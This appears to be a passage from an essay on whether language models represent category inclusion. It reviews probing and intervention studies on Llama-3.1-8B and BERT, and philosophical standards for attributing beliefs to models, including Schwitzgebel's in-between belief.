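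Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, got better results on unseen parts of a hierarchy. They used some branches to estimate a simple mapping from a model's vector for an item to its vector for the category above, then tested the mapping on other branches. With Llama-3.1-8B, the mapping picked the right category for 72% of organisms and 89% of people. The researchers included only facts that the model already answered correctly, so these scores measure how the model encodes those facts, not how many facts it can answer correctly.

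The researchers also checked whether the model uses the information. For example, they altered the vector for "Paris" to remove "part of France" and add "part of Germany", then checked whether "Germany" became the more likely continuation. Such changes succeeded for 57% of organisms and 65% of people. This is evidence that the model uses the information in single steps, but the researchers didn't test whether changing the parent also changes the grandparent. When they read each level separately, Llama's vectors placed dolphins under cetaceans and cetaceans under fish.

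The mappings for different subjects worked in different parts of the vector space, although the hierarchies had a similar shape. Llama may therefore have something between a list and a fully general relation, such as one way of organising organisms and a similar but separate way of organising occupations.

Chains of several steps are harder to recover. According to *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?* (2022), BERT's predictions aren't fully transitive. Cao and colleagues report that when that study's classifier recognised both shorter links in a chain, it also recognised the longer one about 80% of the time. They object that the classifier was also trained on longer links, which made the task easier.

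They trained their own probes only on direct links. With these probes, Llama-3.1-8B scored more than 0.10 (out of 1) above the random baseline for categories two to six steps apart, but below the baseline at nine steps. It scored 0.18 for identifying a hypernym pair correctly in both orders, the best of the models they tested. If the model relied on similarity, its score would be expected to decline with distance, because a robin resembles the average bird more than the average physical object. But direct links may also be poor training for distant ones, so the decline doesn't prove that the model itself relies on similarity.

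Disrupting the information Llama's vectors had taken from the surrounding sentence raised transitivity scores by 0.07 to 0.08, while removing the word itself lowered them by 0.20 to 0.24. The probes seem to have relied more on the word than on its sense in context, so a word whose sense shifts, like "bat", could easily cause errors.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) compared hypernymy and hyponymy in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They reversed the order of the words in each pair and required their probe to give the opposite relation. For Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for hypernymy but from 89% to 65% for hyponymy. The smaller models showed a similar difference.

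A reversed hyponym pair is a hypernym pair, so a probe that had learned only the relation would do equally well on both. This probe did not, so it must have learned something else too, perhaps which kinds of word usually came first. Diera and Scherp nevertheless conclude that the models encode the two relations differently. To support this, they removed the features of Llama's vectors that the probe relied on most for each relation. The probe's answer changed only somewhat more often for hyponym pairs (41%) than for hypernym pairs (35%), but its preference for hyponymy weakened about five times as much as its preference for hypernymy. They infer that Llama stores hypernymy more redundantly. They acknowledge that they measured only changes in the probe's decisions, so the model's own answers might have stayed the same.

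None of these studies measures both a model's internal vectors and the consistency of its answers for the same chain. They support the view that models contain usable information about inclusion, but they can't yet explain why a particular contradiction occurs.

### Whether consistent answers show representation

Consistent answers also don't show that a model represents inclusion as a general relation. Someone could program a computer to look up all twelve answers about spaniels, dogs, mammals and fish in a table. Its answers would never contradict each other, and if the table included the valid converses, it would pass the test on converses too.

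A complete lookup table for 1,000 categories has 999,000 entries. Adding one category creates 2,000 new questions, and the table can't answer any of them until someone fills in the entries. A system that represents inclusion as a general relation could answer many of them after learning only that the new category is a kind of spaniel. Correct answers about invented words are therefore much stronger evidence that a model represents inclusion than a high score on familiar categories, provided that the tester asks about what follows from the fact the model was taught and not just the fact itself.

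BeliefBank's outside solver left Macaw unchanged, so the gain in consistency is evidence about the combined system rather than about Macaw. Even the combined system could not place a new category without a new rule, because people had to write the rules for each category. This weakens the argument that the combined system represents inclusion even if Macaw doesn't, much as a person with pencil and paper can do a long calculation. Reasoning that a model writes out itself is better evidence, because the model has to supply the steps.

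Philosophers have also argued that coherence is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy:* it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence:* it is logically consistent and stays the same when a sentence changes but its meaning doesn't. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
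- *Uniformity:* the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- *Use:* the model draws on it to decide what to write.

Coherence alone doesn't show that a model believes a set of sentences, because many things besides a model's beliefs are coherent. For example, the sentences that most people in the West believe may be roughly consistent, and a model could keep track of them without believing them. Accuracy alone isn't enough either. In earlier work, the same two philosophers examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the sentences included negations.

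These conditions also weaken the argument from inconsistency. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence from models, since people don't have it either. They allow that a model could track truth piecemeal, and would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. This is similar to the difference between storing individual pairs of categories and representing inclusion as a general relation. They report that Donald Davidson took a more demanding view, on which isolated beliefs that don't fit together aren't beliefs at all. But he required only a largely coherent system, so a few contradictions about spaniels would not rule out belief.

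### Models in between

In *In Between* (2001), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often in states where it is not quite right to say either that they believe something or that they don't. He summarises his account of belief in *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015): to believe something is to be disposed to act and react, inwardly and outwardly, like a stereotypical believer. Someone can match the stereotype in some respects and not others.

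A model that says spaniels are dogs, but denies that a scene with a spaniel contains a dog, would match part of the stereotype. On Schwitzgebel's account, there may be no further fact about whether it "really" believes that spaniels are dogs. It would be more useful to ask when it behaves like a believer and when it doesn't. Answers alone can't settle the matter, because the stereotype also includes inward reactions.

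Being in between differs from having a middling degree of confidence. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% in every setting is unsure. Another model might give it 99% in direct questions and 21% in scene questions. That model isn't unsure in either setting, but its average is also 60% if the two are equally common, so the average can't distinguish it from the first model.

Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasts this kind of account with a "deep" one, which identifies belief with whatever produces the pattern of behaviour, such as an internal representation. On a deep account, inconsistent answers are evidence about a hidden state, and the tester has to rule out interference before drawing a conclusion. On Schwitzgebel's account, the pattern of answers is part of what believing is, so a model that answers inconsistently under normal conditions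 to that extent lacks the belief, whatever its internal vectors contain.

### Whether the category itself is indeterminate

If a model's answers vary with wording, it may be unclear what its category includes. Suppose a model denies that headlights are furniture, and answers yes to "Is a headlight a lamp?" but no to "Is a headlight a kind of lamp?" Under the first wording, its category of lamps includes headlights, so it should deny that every lamp is furniture. Under the second, it could consistently say that every lamp is furniture. Neither set of answers contradicts itself, but a tester who mixes the two wordings will record a violation of transitivity.

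A model that answers inconsistently about borderline lamps may still have a category of lamps. It may count desk lamps as lamps and reject bananas in every sensible wording, leaving only the category's boundary unsettled. Whether one category includes another is then unsettled only if it depends on where that boundary is. For example, "Every lamp is an object" would remain true wherever the model put the boundary.

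Inconsistent answers can also come from poor wording. A model that fails on "A robin is a subordinate type of ___" probably still classes robins as birds, and wording may also explain why GPT-4 scored lower on statements than on questions about the same parts. A tester can distinguish these possibilities by asking about every link of a chain in several natural wordings and calculating two violation rates, one within each wording and one across wordings. If the model is consistent within each wording but not across them, and the same objects move in and out of the category each time, it is drawing the category's boundary differently depending on the wording. If violations are just as common within a single wording, shifting boundaries can't explain them.
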